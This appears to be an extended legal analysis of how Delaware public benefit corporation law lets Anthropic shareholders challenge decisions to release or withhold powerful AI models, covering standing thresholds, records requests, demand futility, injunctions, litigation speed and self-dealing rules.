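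A suit on the public's behalf is an even worse investment. If the plaintiff persuades a judge to stop a profitable but dangerous release, the plaintiff's own shares will probably lose value.

In ordinary shareholder cases, lawyers overcome free-riding by working for a share of the proceeds, which the judge usually awards them when a derivative suit brings in money. Delaware judges can also make the company pay the lawyers if a suit achieves something else of value to the company or its shareholders, such as a corrected vote. A plaintiff who loses does not normally have to pay the other side's lawyers. A shareholder can therefore sue without spending a lot of money, provided that a law firm is willing to take the case.

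Law firms probably won't want to take balancing cases. Section 365(c) makes damages improbable unless a director had a conflict of interest, so there will seldom be any money for the lawyers to share. And if an order protects the public at the shareholders' expense, the lawyers may struggle to convince a judge that it benefited the company and so justifies a fee. A plaintiff who wanted such an order would probably need a donor, or a business with its own reasons to fund the case.

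### The likeliest plaintiffs

Anthropic's business partners could already sue. Alongside the public offering, Anthropic sold $26.0 billion of stock to seven technology companies: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. They received 313 million shares, about 2.4 percent of the total, so together they would pass even the old test. Their stock is Class N, which has no votes and does not trade on the Nasdaq. Anthropic might argue that the stock therefore has no market value. That argument seems weak because, under the Anthropic filing, Class N shares generally convert into traded shares when their owner sells them to an unrelated buyer.

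All seven make chips or run data centers, so they would be reluctant to sue Anthropic, one of the world's biggest buyers of computing power. They can instead ask for what they want when they negotiate their next contract with the company.

Google and Microsoft also compete with Anthropic. $2 million is very little for a rival to spend on the chance to delay a product or see internal documents through a lawsuit. But a derivative plaintiff has to represent the other shareholders' interests fairly, and a judge may remove one who does not. A direct competitor would be an obvious candidate for removal, so it would do better to fund somebody else's suit.

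Index funds will soon own a great deal of Anthropic stock. The company is about to join the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies, according to *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026), a German market report, and funds that track the index will have to buy the shares. These funds cannot sell a company's stock just because they dislike its conduct, so they have more reason than most investors to try to change it. But they also compete on low fees, and a fund manager who paid for a lawsuit would raise its own costs and help every competitor that held the stock. Fund managers normally vote and talk to boards in private instead. Shareholder votes count for less at Anthropic than at most companies, which makes a lawsuit somewhat more attractive, but it would be surprising if an index fund were the first to sue.

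Employees know far more than outside investors about what an AI company has built, and some of them own much more than $2 million of stock. But they risk their jobs if they sue, and they have an easier way to apply pressure. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, a campaign by staff, Microsoft and other investors got him back within five days, as TIME recounts, without going to court.

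*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, uses that episode to argue that AI companies' unusual structures restrain ordinary shareholders, while the greater danger to their missions comes from workers and suppliers who have a large stake in future profits and whom the company cannot do without. If that is right, employees who sued would tend to want more products released. There are exceptions, such as Jan Leike, who according to TIME left OpenAI in 2024 complaining that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". A former employee who kept their stock, understood the technology and no longer feared the boss might be the best plaintiff, subject to any confidentiality agreement.

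That leaves campaigners, who sue because they care about the outcome. They can sell the $2 million of stock afterwards, so they lose only the legal fees and any fall in the share price while they hold it. Anthropic has many critics. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a group of scientists signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" the day before its shares began trading. Twenty such people with $100,000 each could meet the threshold, as could twenty people who think Anthropic is far too cautious.

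### One decision in thirteen years

*Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, treats *Drakes Landing* as the court's first decision of any kind on PBCs, thirteen years after Delaware created them. Greco and Guarnera, like Morrison Foerster, describe it more narrowly as the first about a change of control. Either way, the court has issued very few decisions on a form that thousands of companies have adopted. Other suits may have settled or ended without a written opinion.

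Even the plaintiffs in *Drakes Landing* complained about the price, not a neglected public benefit. That fits the incentives, because people will pay for a lawsuit when their own money is at risk.

The lack of cases is not good evidence that boards have balanced competing interests well. Nearly all PBCs are private companies, where shareholders with 2 percent tend to be founders and venture capital firms. They knew about the public benefit when they invested, and they often have board seats or contractual rights that work faster than a lawsuit. Anthropic differs because it has more shareholders who are above the threshold to sue but have no other means of influence than any PBC of comparable size has had.

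### The diversified investor's argument

James McRitchie, a veteran campaigner for shareholders' rights, sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and tried to present harm to the public as harm to shareholders. The Shareholder Commons, a nonprofit that urges investors to think about their whole portfolio, supported the suit, according to *DE Chancery Confirms Fiduciary Duties are Firm-Specific* (2024), a blog post for company lawyers.

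McRitchie argued from the rule that directors owe duties to the company and its shareholders. Sensible shareholders, he reasoned, spread their money across the whole market, so their returns depend more on the economy than on any one company. He concluded that directors should not raise their own company's profits in ways that damage the economy. He accused Meta of doing so, citing, among other things, reports that its own research had connected Instagram with worse body image in one in three teenage girls. Meta's board pointed to $5 billion spent on safety, and McRitchie replied that the company had spent $44 billion on stock buybacks in 2021.

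He added that Mark Zuckerberg, with about $67.6 billion of Meta stock, had a conflict of interest. Zuckerberg would gain if Meta did well even when the rest of the market suffered, but most of Meta's investors would not. If this was a conflict, the directors would have to prove that their decisions were entirely fair.

Judge Travis Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024). He held that a company's directors owe duties to its shareholders as investors in that particular company. Many Delaware Supreme Court decisions rest on this assumption, so a lower court could not discard it even if the alternative were better.

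Laster also doubted that the alternative was better. He cited work by the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock on investors who own shares in several competitors. Such an investor may do best if the competitors all produce less and charge more, which is bad for the public. Microsoft, for example, owns stock in both OpenAI and Anthropic. A shared owner might want the two companies to race less, which could make them safer, but it might also want them to compete less on price.

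### What the PBC form adds to that argument

McRitchie would have had a better claim in one respect if Meta had been a PBC. Section 365(a) requires directors to consider everyone the company materially affects, and that must include other businesses and their owners if an AI system does enough damage to the economy. He could complain that the board had left harm to the rest of his portfolio out of its balancing altogether, without having to show that this harm injured him as a Meta shareholder.

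The first category in section 365(a), shareholders' financial interests, probably would not help him. After Laster's decision, a court would very likely read it as their interest in the value of this company's stock. He would have to argue harm to the wider economy under the other two categories, and the board decides how much weight to give those.

McRitchie's argument about Zuckerberg's stock would also fail at a PBC. Section 365(c) counts a director's stock as a conflict only if it would be one at an ordinary company, and Laster held that Zuckerberg's was not. McRitchie would also have needed $2 million of stock to sue.

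The motive behind his suit would be stronger with AI than with social media. A fund might have $20 billion in Anthropic and $980 billion in other companies. If Anthropic used a decisive capability to take over other industries, its shares might double, earning the fund $20 billion. But if the rest of the market fell by 5 percent as a result, the fund would lose $49 billion on its other holdings. It would have good reason to want the capability held back, or sold cheaply to all the other companies it owned. A diversified investor might thus sue for either outcome, for financial reasons that Anthropic's other shareholders might not share.

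### Whether shareholders should be the enforcers

Laster considered company law "the wrong tool for the job" of preventing harm to outsiders. A company that disliked strict rules in Delaware could move to another state. He preferred regulations, which apply to every company and which directors may not knowingly break for profit. He also quoted Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, who argued that if company law is to protect workers or the environment, it should give enforceable rights to the people concerned.

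The PBC statute gives the public no right to sue over a company's mission. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told TIME in 2024 that he knew of no way for the public to enforce the mission in court, and that PBC status gave the board "a flexibility, not a mandate".

A decent reply is that the alternatives to shareholder suits are worse than they look. Regulation may arrive too late. State attorneys general can enforce the duties of nonprofits, but Tallarita describes them as too busy and understaffed to do much of it. If any chatbot user could sue, the courts would be overwhelmed. Strine himself has become more sympathetic to reforming companies from within and, as Laster notes, has called for wider use of PBCs.

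Unlike a vote, a lawsuit also needs only one willing shareholder. *Amoral Drift* summarizes the work of the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who think that shareholders act on their conscience only to the extent that they feel responsible for the result. One vote among billions changes nothing, so even a decent investor may accept an offer from a buyer who will run the company badly. But a single plaintiff above the threshold can start a case, and the other shareholders cannot outvote her. That power is probably more likely than anything else to make a shareholder feel responsible.

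Section 367 limits who may sue by how much stock they own, regardless of their motives. An investor angry about a withheld product can therefore use it as easily as a campaigner trying to stop a dangerous release, by arguing that the board gave too little weight to shareholders' financial interests. The investor may also find it much easier to pay for the case. A hedge fund with $5 billion of Anthropic stock would gain $500 million if a forced release raised the price by 10 percent, which would cover almost any legal bill. A campaigner would have to ask donors to cover theirs, even after winning.

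## From complaint to court order

A shareholder who owns enough stock can file a complaint, but most suits over the balancing duty would probably end before a judge heard any evidence. A plaintiff who got further would mainly be seeking a court order, because directors will hardly ever have to pay damages. An order to hold a model back is much easier to get than an order to release one.

### Getting the company's records

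A complaint has to allege facts, but the facts about an unreleased AI model are inside the company. Section 220 of Delaware's company law lets any shareholder inspect certain records for a proper purpose. Investigating wrongdoing is a proper purpose if the shareholder has a "credible basis" for suspecting it. This standard is very low, and a detailed newspaper report may meet it. If the company refuses or does not answer within five business days, the shareholder can ask the Court of Chancery to order the inspection.

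Section 220 has no minimum stake, so the owner of a single Anthropic share can use it. The ownership threshold in section 367 applies to actions "to enforce the balancing requirement", and a request to read minutes does not seem to be such an action. The company might object that the shareholder owns too little stock to bring the lawsuit they are investigating. In *AmerisourceBergen v. Lebanon County Employees' Retirement Fund* (2020), the Delaware Supreme Court accepted that a judge may refuse an inspection if the shareholder's only aim is a lawsuit that would be "dead on arrival" for a procedural reason such as standing. A small shareholder would therefore be wise to state other aims as well, such as persuading larger shareholders to act.

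Judges used to order companies to hand over emails and text messages when the formal records left too much out. In March 2025, the legislature narrowed section 220 to a fixed list of documents. The useful ones here are the minutes of board and committee meetings, the materials directors received in connection with an action they took, and the questionnaires directors fill in about their independence. To get anything else, a shareholder must normally show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the record is essential. If a listed company has no minutes, a judge can order it to produce the nearest equivalent.

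Suppose Anthropic's researchers test an unreleased model, find that it designs new models better than they do, and write a 200-page report. The board reads a ten-page summary and votes to use the model in-house. A shareholder would probably get the minutes and the summary, but not the full report, the test results or the researchers' messages. If the directors read the summary but never voted, the company could argue that they took no action and that the shareholder is not entitled to the summary either. If the executives never told the board about the model, there would be no board records to hand over. The lack of records would help a plaintiff, since the safe harbor protects only informed decisions.

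The minutes may not help a plaintiff much. Lawyers such as Greco and Guarnera advise boards to record that they considered all three interests, so she will be reading minutes written partly to defend against suits like hers. The company can also insist that she keep the documents confidential and that the judge may read all of them, not just the passages she quotes.

Public filings provide little of the missing information. In *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Rijo (2026) reviewed the 33 exhibits that Anthropic filed with its registration statement. They show that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, so a board that withheld a lucrative model might lose funding as well as sales. A plaintiff who suspected the board of releasing a dangerous model to keep Google's money would want to see the revenue targets. Anthropic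 redacted them, as federal rules allow for confidential terms that a company considers immaterial. Under section 220, a shareholder could probably see the targets only if the directors had them on hand when they acted.

### Asking the board to sue

The board normally controls the company's legal claims, so Rule 23.1 of the Court of Chancery requires a derivative plaintiff either to ask the board to sue or to explain in detail why asking would be futile. This rule applies to PBCs as it does to other corporations.

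Rather than ask the board to sue, nearly all shareholders try to show that asking would be futile. A shareholder who asks concedes that the board can consider the request impartially, and if the board then refuses, a judge will treat the refusal as an ordinary business decision.

The test for futility comes from *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021). Facebook had planned to issue non-voting stock so that Mark Zuckerberg could give away most of his shares and keep control. Shareholders sued, and the company dropped the plan shortly before trial. By then it had spent more than $20 million on its defense, and it later paid $68.7 million to the shareholders' lawyers. A union benefit fund wanted the directors to repay this money to Facebook. The Delaware Supreme Court told judges to ask three questions about each director:

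- Did the director receive a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct?
- Does the director face a substantial likelihood of liability on any of the claims?
- Does the director lack independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such liability?

A shareholder may sue without asking the board if at least half of the directors fail one or more of these questions. Half is enough because an evenly divided board normally cannot vote to sue.

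The union fund could not disqualify enough of Facebook's directors. It challenged Reed Hastings, then the head of Netflix, among others, because Netflix did business with Facebook and Hastings shared Zuckerberg's interest in large-scale philanthropy. The court found these ties far too weak to show that he could not be impartial.

Hastings is now a director of Anthropic. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) described the board's seven seats as of October 2026, shortly before the company went public. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and preferred shareholders had elected Yasmin Razavi. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had elected Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and its fourth seat was vacant. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provides for the Trust's directors to make up a majority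 after the company goes public as well.

With six directors, a plaintiff would have to disqualify three, and could do so without challenging any director the Trust chose. If the Trust filled its vacancy, she would have to disqualify four, including at least one the Trust chose.

Suppose the shareholder claims that the six directors gave too little consideration to the public when they released a powerful model. Directors who own stock may have become richer, but so did every other shareholder, and owning stock does not normally create a conflict by itself. None of the directors is likely to be liable, for reasons related to damages that apply at nearly every Delaware company. Daniela Amodei is surely not independent of her brother, but this matters only if he received a personal benefit or faces liability himself. The claim would fail on all three questions for every director, and the case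 would end.

The Trust's power over its directors does not change this result, because a director who wanted to please the trustees would depend on people with no financial interest in the decision. Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which excuses it from having a majority of independent directors. Pointing this out would not help much either, because Delaware judges apply their own test to the particular decision.

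The plaintiff would have a better chance if the decision enriched a particular person. For example, if the board gave exclusive use of a model to a firm the Amodeis owned, both Amodeis would have a personal stake, and she would need to show only that one or two other directors could not be impartial.

### Suing directly instead

The demand rule applies only to derivative suits. Under the leading case, *Tooley v. Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette* (2004), a suit over a dangerous release would normally be derivative, because the release would harm shareholders only by lowering the price of their stock.

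A plaintiff who wanted a court order rather than money could rely on an older case, *Grimes v. Donald* (1996). The board of DSC Communications, a telecommunications company, had signed an employment contract promising its chief executive a large payment if he decided that the board was interfering too much. A shareholder claimed that the directors had given up their legal duty to manage the company. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this claim was direct, because the shareholder wanted to cancel the contract, not to win money for the company. He still lost, because the court did not think the board had given up its power.

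Ordinary Delaware law makes the board responsible for managing the company, and section 365(a) adds that a PBC's board must balance three interests in doing so. A shareholder could argue that a board which never balances them has abandoned its legal role, much as the shareholder in *Grimes* claimed, and that she can therefore sue directly for an order. The word "individual" in section 367 helps this argument a little. A judge might worry that every plaintiff would then escape the demand rule by leaving damages out of the complaint. No Delaware court has ruled on the argument, but it is probably a plaintiff's best chance of avoiding the demand rule when the board has no conflicts.

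### Where the case would be heard

Section 115 of Delaware's company law allows a company's charter or bylaws to require that claims about directors' duties be brought only in Delaware courts. A typical clause, from the small drug developer Contineum, names the Court of Chancery as the only forum for derivative suits, for claims that directors breached their fiduciary duties, and for claims under Delaware's company law or the company's own charter. Rijo counts five charter and bylaw documents among Anthropic's exhibits. Listing shares today without an exclusive-forum clause would be very unusual.

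A clause requiring shareholders to sue in Delaware's Court of Chancery would do little harm to a plaintiff's case. Without it, she could sue in California, where Anthropic has its headquarters, but a California judge would also apply Delaware law to the directors' duties. The Court of Chancery hears more of these cases than any other court and moves faster than most.

The ownership threshold for suing would matter much more if Anthropic left Delaware. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Pushed to Stay in Delaware* (2026), some investors, including the head of stewardship at New York State's public pension fund, urged both companies to stay because Delaware protects shareholders' access to the courts. SpaceX had moved to Texas, which since 2025 has allowed listed companies to bar derivative suits by shareholders who own less than 3 percent. At a company worth $1.57 trillion, a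 3 percent stake costs $47 billion. Anthropic listed as a Delaware company, but it could move if the board and the shareholders approved, and the founder share carries just over half of the general vote.

### The motion to dismiss

The directors' lawyers will start by asking the judge to dismiss the case, usually arguing both that the plaintiff should have asked the board to sue and that the facts she alleges would not amount to a breach even if true. The test for the second argument is fairly generous to plaintiffs, because a breach need only be "reasonably conceivable". But a plaintiff suing a PBC must allege facts that would take the decision outside the safe harbor. She normally has to do so without the company's emails, because judges tend to postpone the exchange of evidence until they have ruled on the motion.

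The shareholders of MPower failed at this stage in *Drakes Landing* because they complained only about the price of a deal that their directors approved. A plaintiff suing an AI company would have to allege more than that the company serves humanity badly. Experts interviewed for ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) said that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society, and a board that chose a poor measure would still have considered the public benefit. A complaint has a better chance if it can quote minutes showing that the board discussed only sales when it approved a release.

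If the judge denies the motion to dismiss, the plaintiff's lawyers can demand test results and internal messages and question the directors under oath. A company with a secret capability would pay a good deal to avoid that, so many of the suits that survive would probably settle.

A judge has to approve the settlement of a derivative suit. When there is little money to recover, settlements often consist of changes to how the company runs itself. An AI company might promise that a board committee will review every major release, or that directors will receive the full safety report, not just a summary. These are small gains, but more plaintiffs have won concessions like these than have won orders against a disinterested board.

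### Why directors would hardly ever pay

In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held directors personally liable for carelessness because they had approved the sale of their company after a meeting of about two hours, though no one accused them of dishonesty. The price of directors' insurance was already rising sharply, and companies feared that nobody would join a board. The legislature responded the next year with section 102(b)(7), which allows a charter to free directors from paying damages for breaching the duty of care. Nearly every listed Delaware company has adopted this protection, called exculpation. It does not cover disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of the law or improper personal benefits.

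A plaintiff who wants damages will therefore try to describe a failure to balance as bad faith or disloyalty. Section 365(c) of the Delaware Code makes this very hard. If a director had no conflict of interest, a failure to balance does not count as either one for the purposes of exculpation, "unless the certificate of incorporation so provides". Before 2020 a PBC had this protection only if its charter included it, but now it is the default. A company could remove it to prove it was serious about its mission, but that would expose its directors to damages, and few people would want to serve on its board.

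Section 365(c) also applies to section 145, which governs when a company may pay its directors' legal bills. In a derivative suit, a company can generally cover a director's defense costs if the director acted in good faith, but not the damages, because it would be reimbursing the director for money paid to the company itself. Rijo lists an indemnification agreement, a contract to cover such costs, among Anthropic's exhibits. Insurance can cover many of the damages, so even directors who lose might pay nothing themselves.

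Officers have less protection than directors. Since 2022 a charter has been able to exculpate senior officers too, but not from claims that belong to the company. A chief executive who carelessly released a dangerous model without telling the board could in principle owe the company damages. The board would decide whether to sue for them, unless a shareholder could show that asking the board to sue would be futile.

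A court would also have difficulty calculating how much the directors owed the company. If a model harms thousands of people but is very profitable, the company has lost nothing until the victims or the government sue it. If the board withholds a model, the company's loss is whatever the model would have earned, and the court would have to estimate the effects of prices, competitors and chance events on a product that was never sold. A judge could therefore find a breach but still conclude that the plaintiff had not proved any loss.

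### An order to stop

A plaintiff who wants to block a release cannot wait for a trial, so she will ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts until the judge has decided the whole case. She must show three things:

- She has a reasonable probability of winning at trial.
- Without the order there will be irreparable harm, which means harm that money awarded later could not repair.
- The harm without the order would be greater than the harm the order itself would do.

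In an emergency, a judge can grant a temporary restraining order within a day or two on a weaker showing that the claim is at least "colorable", meaning not frivolous. The order usually lasts only until the judge can hold a proper hearing.

The first requirement, a reasonable probability of winning, will defeat most balancing suits because the plaintiff cannot overcome the safe harbor. The other two are easier for her to meet. An AI system that helps people build weapons or escapes its developer's control would do harm that no payment could repair. Judges usually look for harm to the plaintiff or the company rather than the world, but a disaster of that size would probably ruin the company too.

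Exculpation, which can protect directors from paying damages, may even help shareholders show the irreparable harm needed for an injunction. In a 2011 dispute over the sale of Del Monte Foods, Travis Laster of the Court of Chancery reasoned that money was a poor substitute for an injunction because exculpation might leave the shareholders with no one to collect it from.

The company would reply that a delay would hurt it badly while its competitors carried on. This argument is serious because an injunction against Anthropic would not bind OpenAI, Google or anyone in China. A judge would have to consider whether the order would make the public safer or just change who releases such a system first.

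The plaintiff would also have to put up security, usually a bond, to cover the company's losses if the order turned out to be a mistake. Rijo reported Anthropic's first-half revenue as $16.3 billion, or about $2.7 billion a month. If a delayed model would have brought in a tenth of that, each month of delay would cost Anthropic about $270 million in sales. A wrongly restrained company can generally recover no more than the bond, so Anthropic would ask for a very large one. The judge has discretion to set a much lower figure. If the bond were close to what Anthropic asked for, a campaigner with $2 million of stock could be unable to afford it, even after persuading the judge that the order was justified.

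### An order to act

A shareholder who wants a model released needs a mandatory injunction, a court order requiring the company to act. The Delaware Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *C&J Energy Services v. City of Miami General Employees' and Sanitation Employees' Retirement Trust* made such orders harder to get.

C&J, an oilfield services company, had agreed to combine with part of a larger competitor, Nabors, in a deal that would give Nabors a majority of the stock. A pension fund objected that C&J's board had not looked for other buyers. A Chancery judge delayed the shareholders' vote for 30 days and ordered C&J to look for a better offer in the meantime. The Supreme Court reversed the decision 25 days later. It held that a judge may not order a company to take positive action without either finding the facts at a trial or relying only on undisputed facts, and the Chancery judge had done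 neither. No rival bidder had appeared, and the shareholders could reject the deal by voting against it.

In a lawsuit over a withheld AI model, the company would say that the model was dangerous, and the plaintiff's experts would say that its safeguards were good enough. Because these facts would be in dispute from the start, the plaintiff would need a full trial before she could get an order to release the model.

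She would also struggle to show irreparable harm. Lost profits are a financial loss, which damages can usually compensate, although she could use Laster's point about exculpation. If she argued that the model could cure diseases, the irreparable harm would be to patients, but she would be suing as an investor.

She might be able to ask for an order to stop if the facts were different. If thousands of hospitals already used a model and the board planned to withdraw it, an order against the withdrawal would leave things as they are, so she could ask for it before trial. But a plaintiff who wants to restrain the company once a model is on sale has to ask the judge to make the company take it back from its customers, and a judge may well see that as an order to act.

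### Sending the decision back to the board

If a plaintiff won, the judge would most likely order the board to decide again. Section 365(a) does not prescribe a result, so the natural remedy for a board that never balanced the required interests is an order to balance them. If the board had approved a release, the judge could keep the model off the market until the board reconsidered. If a conflict of interest had tainted the first decision, the judge could leave the new decision to directors who had no conflict.

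The board could then make the same decision again a week later, this time after reading the safety report, discussing all three interests, and recording both in the minutes. That would probably put the decision within the safe harbor. A suit like this would force the directors to think before they act without requiring them to reach a particular conclusion. Some directors might change their minds after reading the report, but it is hard to say how often.

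To ban a release permanently, a judge would have to go much further and find that no sensible board could approve it. To order a release, the judge would have to find that no sensible board could withhold the model, and then set the terms of sale. Judges are reluctant to issue orders that would require them to supervise a business for years.

Delaware judges sometimes order companies to take very large steps. In *In re IBP, Inc. Shareholders Litigation* (2001), the Court of Chancery ordered Tyson Foods to complete its purchase of IBP, a meat packer, after Tyson tried to back out. But their signed contract already set the price and terms, so the judge did not have to invent them. An AI company that had signed a contract to supply a model might face a similar order, but the customer would be the one to request it, not a shareholder.

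### How fast the court moves

The Court of Chancery can move very quickly in urgent cases. To get a fast schedule, a plaintiff has to show a colorable claim and a real possibility of irreparable harm. *Drakes Landing* was not expedited and took almost a year from complaint to dismissal.

In November 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The table compares the lengths of three fast cases with how much time horizons would grow over the same number of days at METR's rate.

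| Case | Ruling | Days from filing to ruling | Growth in time horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Paramount v. QVC* (1993) | Blocked parts of a merger deal before trial | 34 | 1.2 times |
| *Third Point v. Ruprecht* (2014) | Refused before trial to block a takeover defense at Sotheby's | 38 | 1.3 times |
| *Akorn v. Fresenius* (2018) | Let a buyer abandon a merger, after a trial | 161 | 2.8 times |

A preliminary ruling takes about a third of one doubling period, so the technology would be roughly the same as when the plaintiff filed. An appeal can also be fast. For example, the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the *Paramount* order after 15 days.

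A trial is much slower in these terms. METR found that the best public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours. At the same rate of growth, models could manage tasks of about 75 hours by the end of a case as long as *Akorn*, and tasks eight to ten times as long as at the start by the end of one as long as *Drakes Landing*. By then the model in dispute would be obsolete, and the company might have used it to build two or three successors not covered by the complaint. Time horizons are measured mostly on software tasks and do not measure danger, and the doubling may slow down, but models would still improve while the case was pending.

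The difference in speed favors plaintiffs who want to block a release. They can get an answer in five or six weeks, while a plaintiff who wants to force a release needs a trial. After five months, every competitor may sell a capability that was decisive when she filed. If the closest rival is six months behind, a wrongly granted order blocking a release would use up most of the company's lead if it lasted as long as the *Akorn* case.

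Collecting evidence takes time as well. A dispute over records under section 220 can last for months, and a plaintiff who waits for the minutes may lose her chance to stop the release. If she files at once, she has to rely on press reports and leaks, and she risks a quick dismissal like the one in *Drakes Landing*. A plaintiff who gets a fast schedule may also get evidence from the company quickly, but she first has to persuade the judge that her claim is colorable.

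### Secret and irreversible acts

The fast cases in the table concerned two mergers and a takeover defense, all of which the companies had announced. Mergers require filings and shareholder votes, so shareholders usually have weeks to sue. But an AI company can start using a new model internally without telling anyone. Federal rules require a listed company to report a major contract only if it is outside the ordinary course of business, and the report isn't due until four business days after signing. No similar rule requires the company to report that it has finished training a model.

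Secrecy is less of an obstacle to a claim for damages. Delaware courts normally expect shareholders to sue within three years, and they can extend that time if the directors concealed what they did. A plaintiff who finds out two years later can therefore still seek damages, but this is the least valuable claim because section 365(c) makes an award unlikely.

If the company is still using the model when the shareholder finds out, a judge can order it to stop. The order would not undo what the model had already done, such as designing its successor. A judge can also cancel a contract that a disloyal board signed, and perhaps make the directors give up what they personally gained.

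A court can order almost no remedy for some acts once they are done. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can copy them within hours, and those who do are not parties to the case. The same problem arises if the company gives the weights to a foreign government. To prevent either act, a shareholder has to learn of the plan before the company carries it out, which in practice means that someone inside the company has to tell her.

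## Shareholder claims that do not rest on the balancing duty

Section 367 restricts only suits to enforce the balancing duty. The owner of a single share can still sue a PBC's directors for the same wrongs as directors of any other Delaware company, such as using the company for their own benefit, knowingly breaking the law, or ignoring a danger that could destroy the business. A shareholder who bought stock because of a false statement can also sue under federal securities law. In deciding any of these claims, a judge would not consider whether the company was putting its technology to good use.

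### Directors who use the company for themselves

A plaintiff who alleges self-dealing must show that a director or controlling shareholder was on both sides of a deal, or got something from it that the other shareholders did not. Traditionally, the defendants then had to prove that the deal was entirely fair.

The leading case on fairness is *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983). Signal, a conglomerate, owned 50.5 percent of UOP and bought the rest for $21 a share. Two UOP directors who also worked for Signal had used UOP's information to conclude in a study that any price up to $24 would be a good investment for Signal, but UOP's other directors never saw the study. The Delaware Supreme Court held that Signal had not shown the deal to be fair. Judges have since looked at both fair dealing (who started the deal, how the two sides negotiated it and what they disclosed) and fair price. The trial court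 later awarded UOP's former shareholders another $1 a share.

Executives of an AI company could easily misuse its best model in this way. A chief executive might have an unreleased model pick investments for his private fund, or let a start-up he owns use it to design drugs. A plaintiff could ask the judge to stop him and make him hand over the profits.

The outcome is less clear if he used the model to gain political influence and took no money. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter defines a director's conflict as any "actual or potential benefit" that shareholders in general do not share and that would be expected to impair the director's judgment. Political power seems to fit that definition. But Delaware cases are nearly always about money or keeping control of the company, and a judge would also want to know how the company had been hurt.

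Some Tesla shareholders have brought a claim of this kind over AI. According to *Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds Tesla's Texas Forum Bylaw*, a note by the law firm Fenwick, they accused Elon Musk of taking business opportunities that belonged to Tesla and giving them to xAI, his own AI company. They filed three derivative suits in Delaware in May and June 2024, after Tesla had proposed moving to Texas. They filed the last one a few hours before shareholders approved the move and a bylaw requiring such cases to be heard in Texas.

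In April 2026, the Court of Chancery enforced the bylaw and dismissed all three suits. Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Chancery Rejects "Race to the Courthouse"* (2026) explains that shareholders have no vested right to a particular court, and that these shareholders knew about the bylaw before they sued. The shareholders appealed on May 13, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Tesla Investors Look to Revive Final Delaware Cases Against Musk* (2026). If the ruling stands, an AI company might be able to move a self-dealing case out of Delaware even after a shareholder has filed it.

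### How section 144 protects conflicted deals

Delaware's legislature rewrote section 144 of the company law in March 2025 to make conflicted deals easier to defend. If a director or officer has a conflict, a judge can neither award damages against that person nor grant an order because of the conflict, provided that one of three things is true:

- A majority of the disinterested directors knew the material facts and approved the deal in good faith and without gross negligence.
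- A majority of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders, who were informed and not coerced, approved it.
- The deal was fair to the company and its shareholders.

For deals with a controlling shareholder, the directors' approval must come from a committee of at least two disinterested directors that can reject the deal. Earlier case law required approval by both a committee and the other shareholders, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*. Only a buyout that takes the company private still needs both.

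On February 27, 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*, the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected shareholders' argument that the legislature had unconstitutionally stripped the Court of Chancery of its power to grant relief. According to Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026), section 144's protection covers court orders as well as damages. A shareholder who wants to stop a conflicted use of a model therefore can't get around section 144 by asking only for a court order.

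Suppose OpenAI Group let the OpenAI Foundation use a decisive capability free of charge for medical research. The Foundation is a controlling shareholder under section 144 because it can choose all the Group's directors, and it would be getting something that Microsoft and the other shareholders were not. If a committee of two disinterested directors negotiated the terms and approved them in good faith, Microsoft could not challenge the deal as self-dealing. Under section 144, appointment by the Foundation is not by itself evidence of a conflict, so Microsoft could not disqualify the two directors on that ground alone. It would have a better argument against a director who also sat on the Foundation's board.

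Listing on a stock exchange gives directors more protection against claims that they had a conflict of interest. If a listed company's board finds that a director meets the exchange's independence test, a judge must presume that the director is disinterested in any deal to which he or she is not a party. A plaintiff can overcome this presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts". Anthropic's listing therefore made it harder to sue over a conflict of interest, although it made suits over the balancing duty cheaper.

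The protection still depends on the board doing its job. Judge Lori Will, in *Dodiya v. Franklin* (2026), refused to apply it at the first stage of a case about Whole Earth Brands, a maker of sweeteners. According to the complaint, the chief executive secretly sent his father's investment firm a report valuing the company at $9.73 a share. The board found out and put him on leave, but later sent him confidential papers and let him attend a meeting where directors discussed the sale. His father's company bought Whole Earth for $4.875 a share. The committee that negotiated the sale kept minutes for only two of its twenty meetings.

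Will thought it reasonably conceivable that the board had been grossly negligent and had misinformed the shareholders before they voted, so neither the board's approval nor the shareholders' counted at that stage. She still dismissed the claims against all the directors except the chief executive and a colleague who had secretly negotiated a $1.4 million consulting contract. The others had no conflict, and the company's charter exculpated them. A board that was just as careless about who could use a powerful model would probably lose the protection of section 144, but most of its members still would not have to pay damages.

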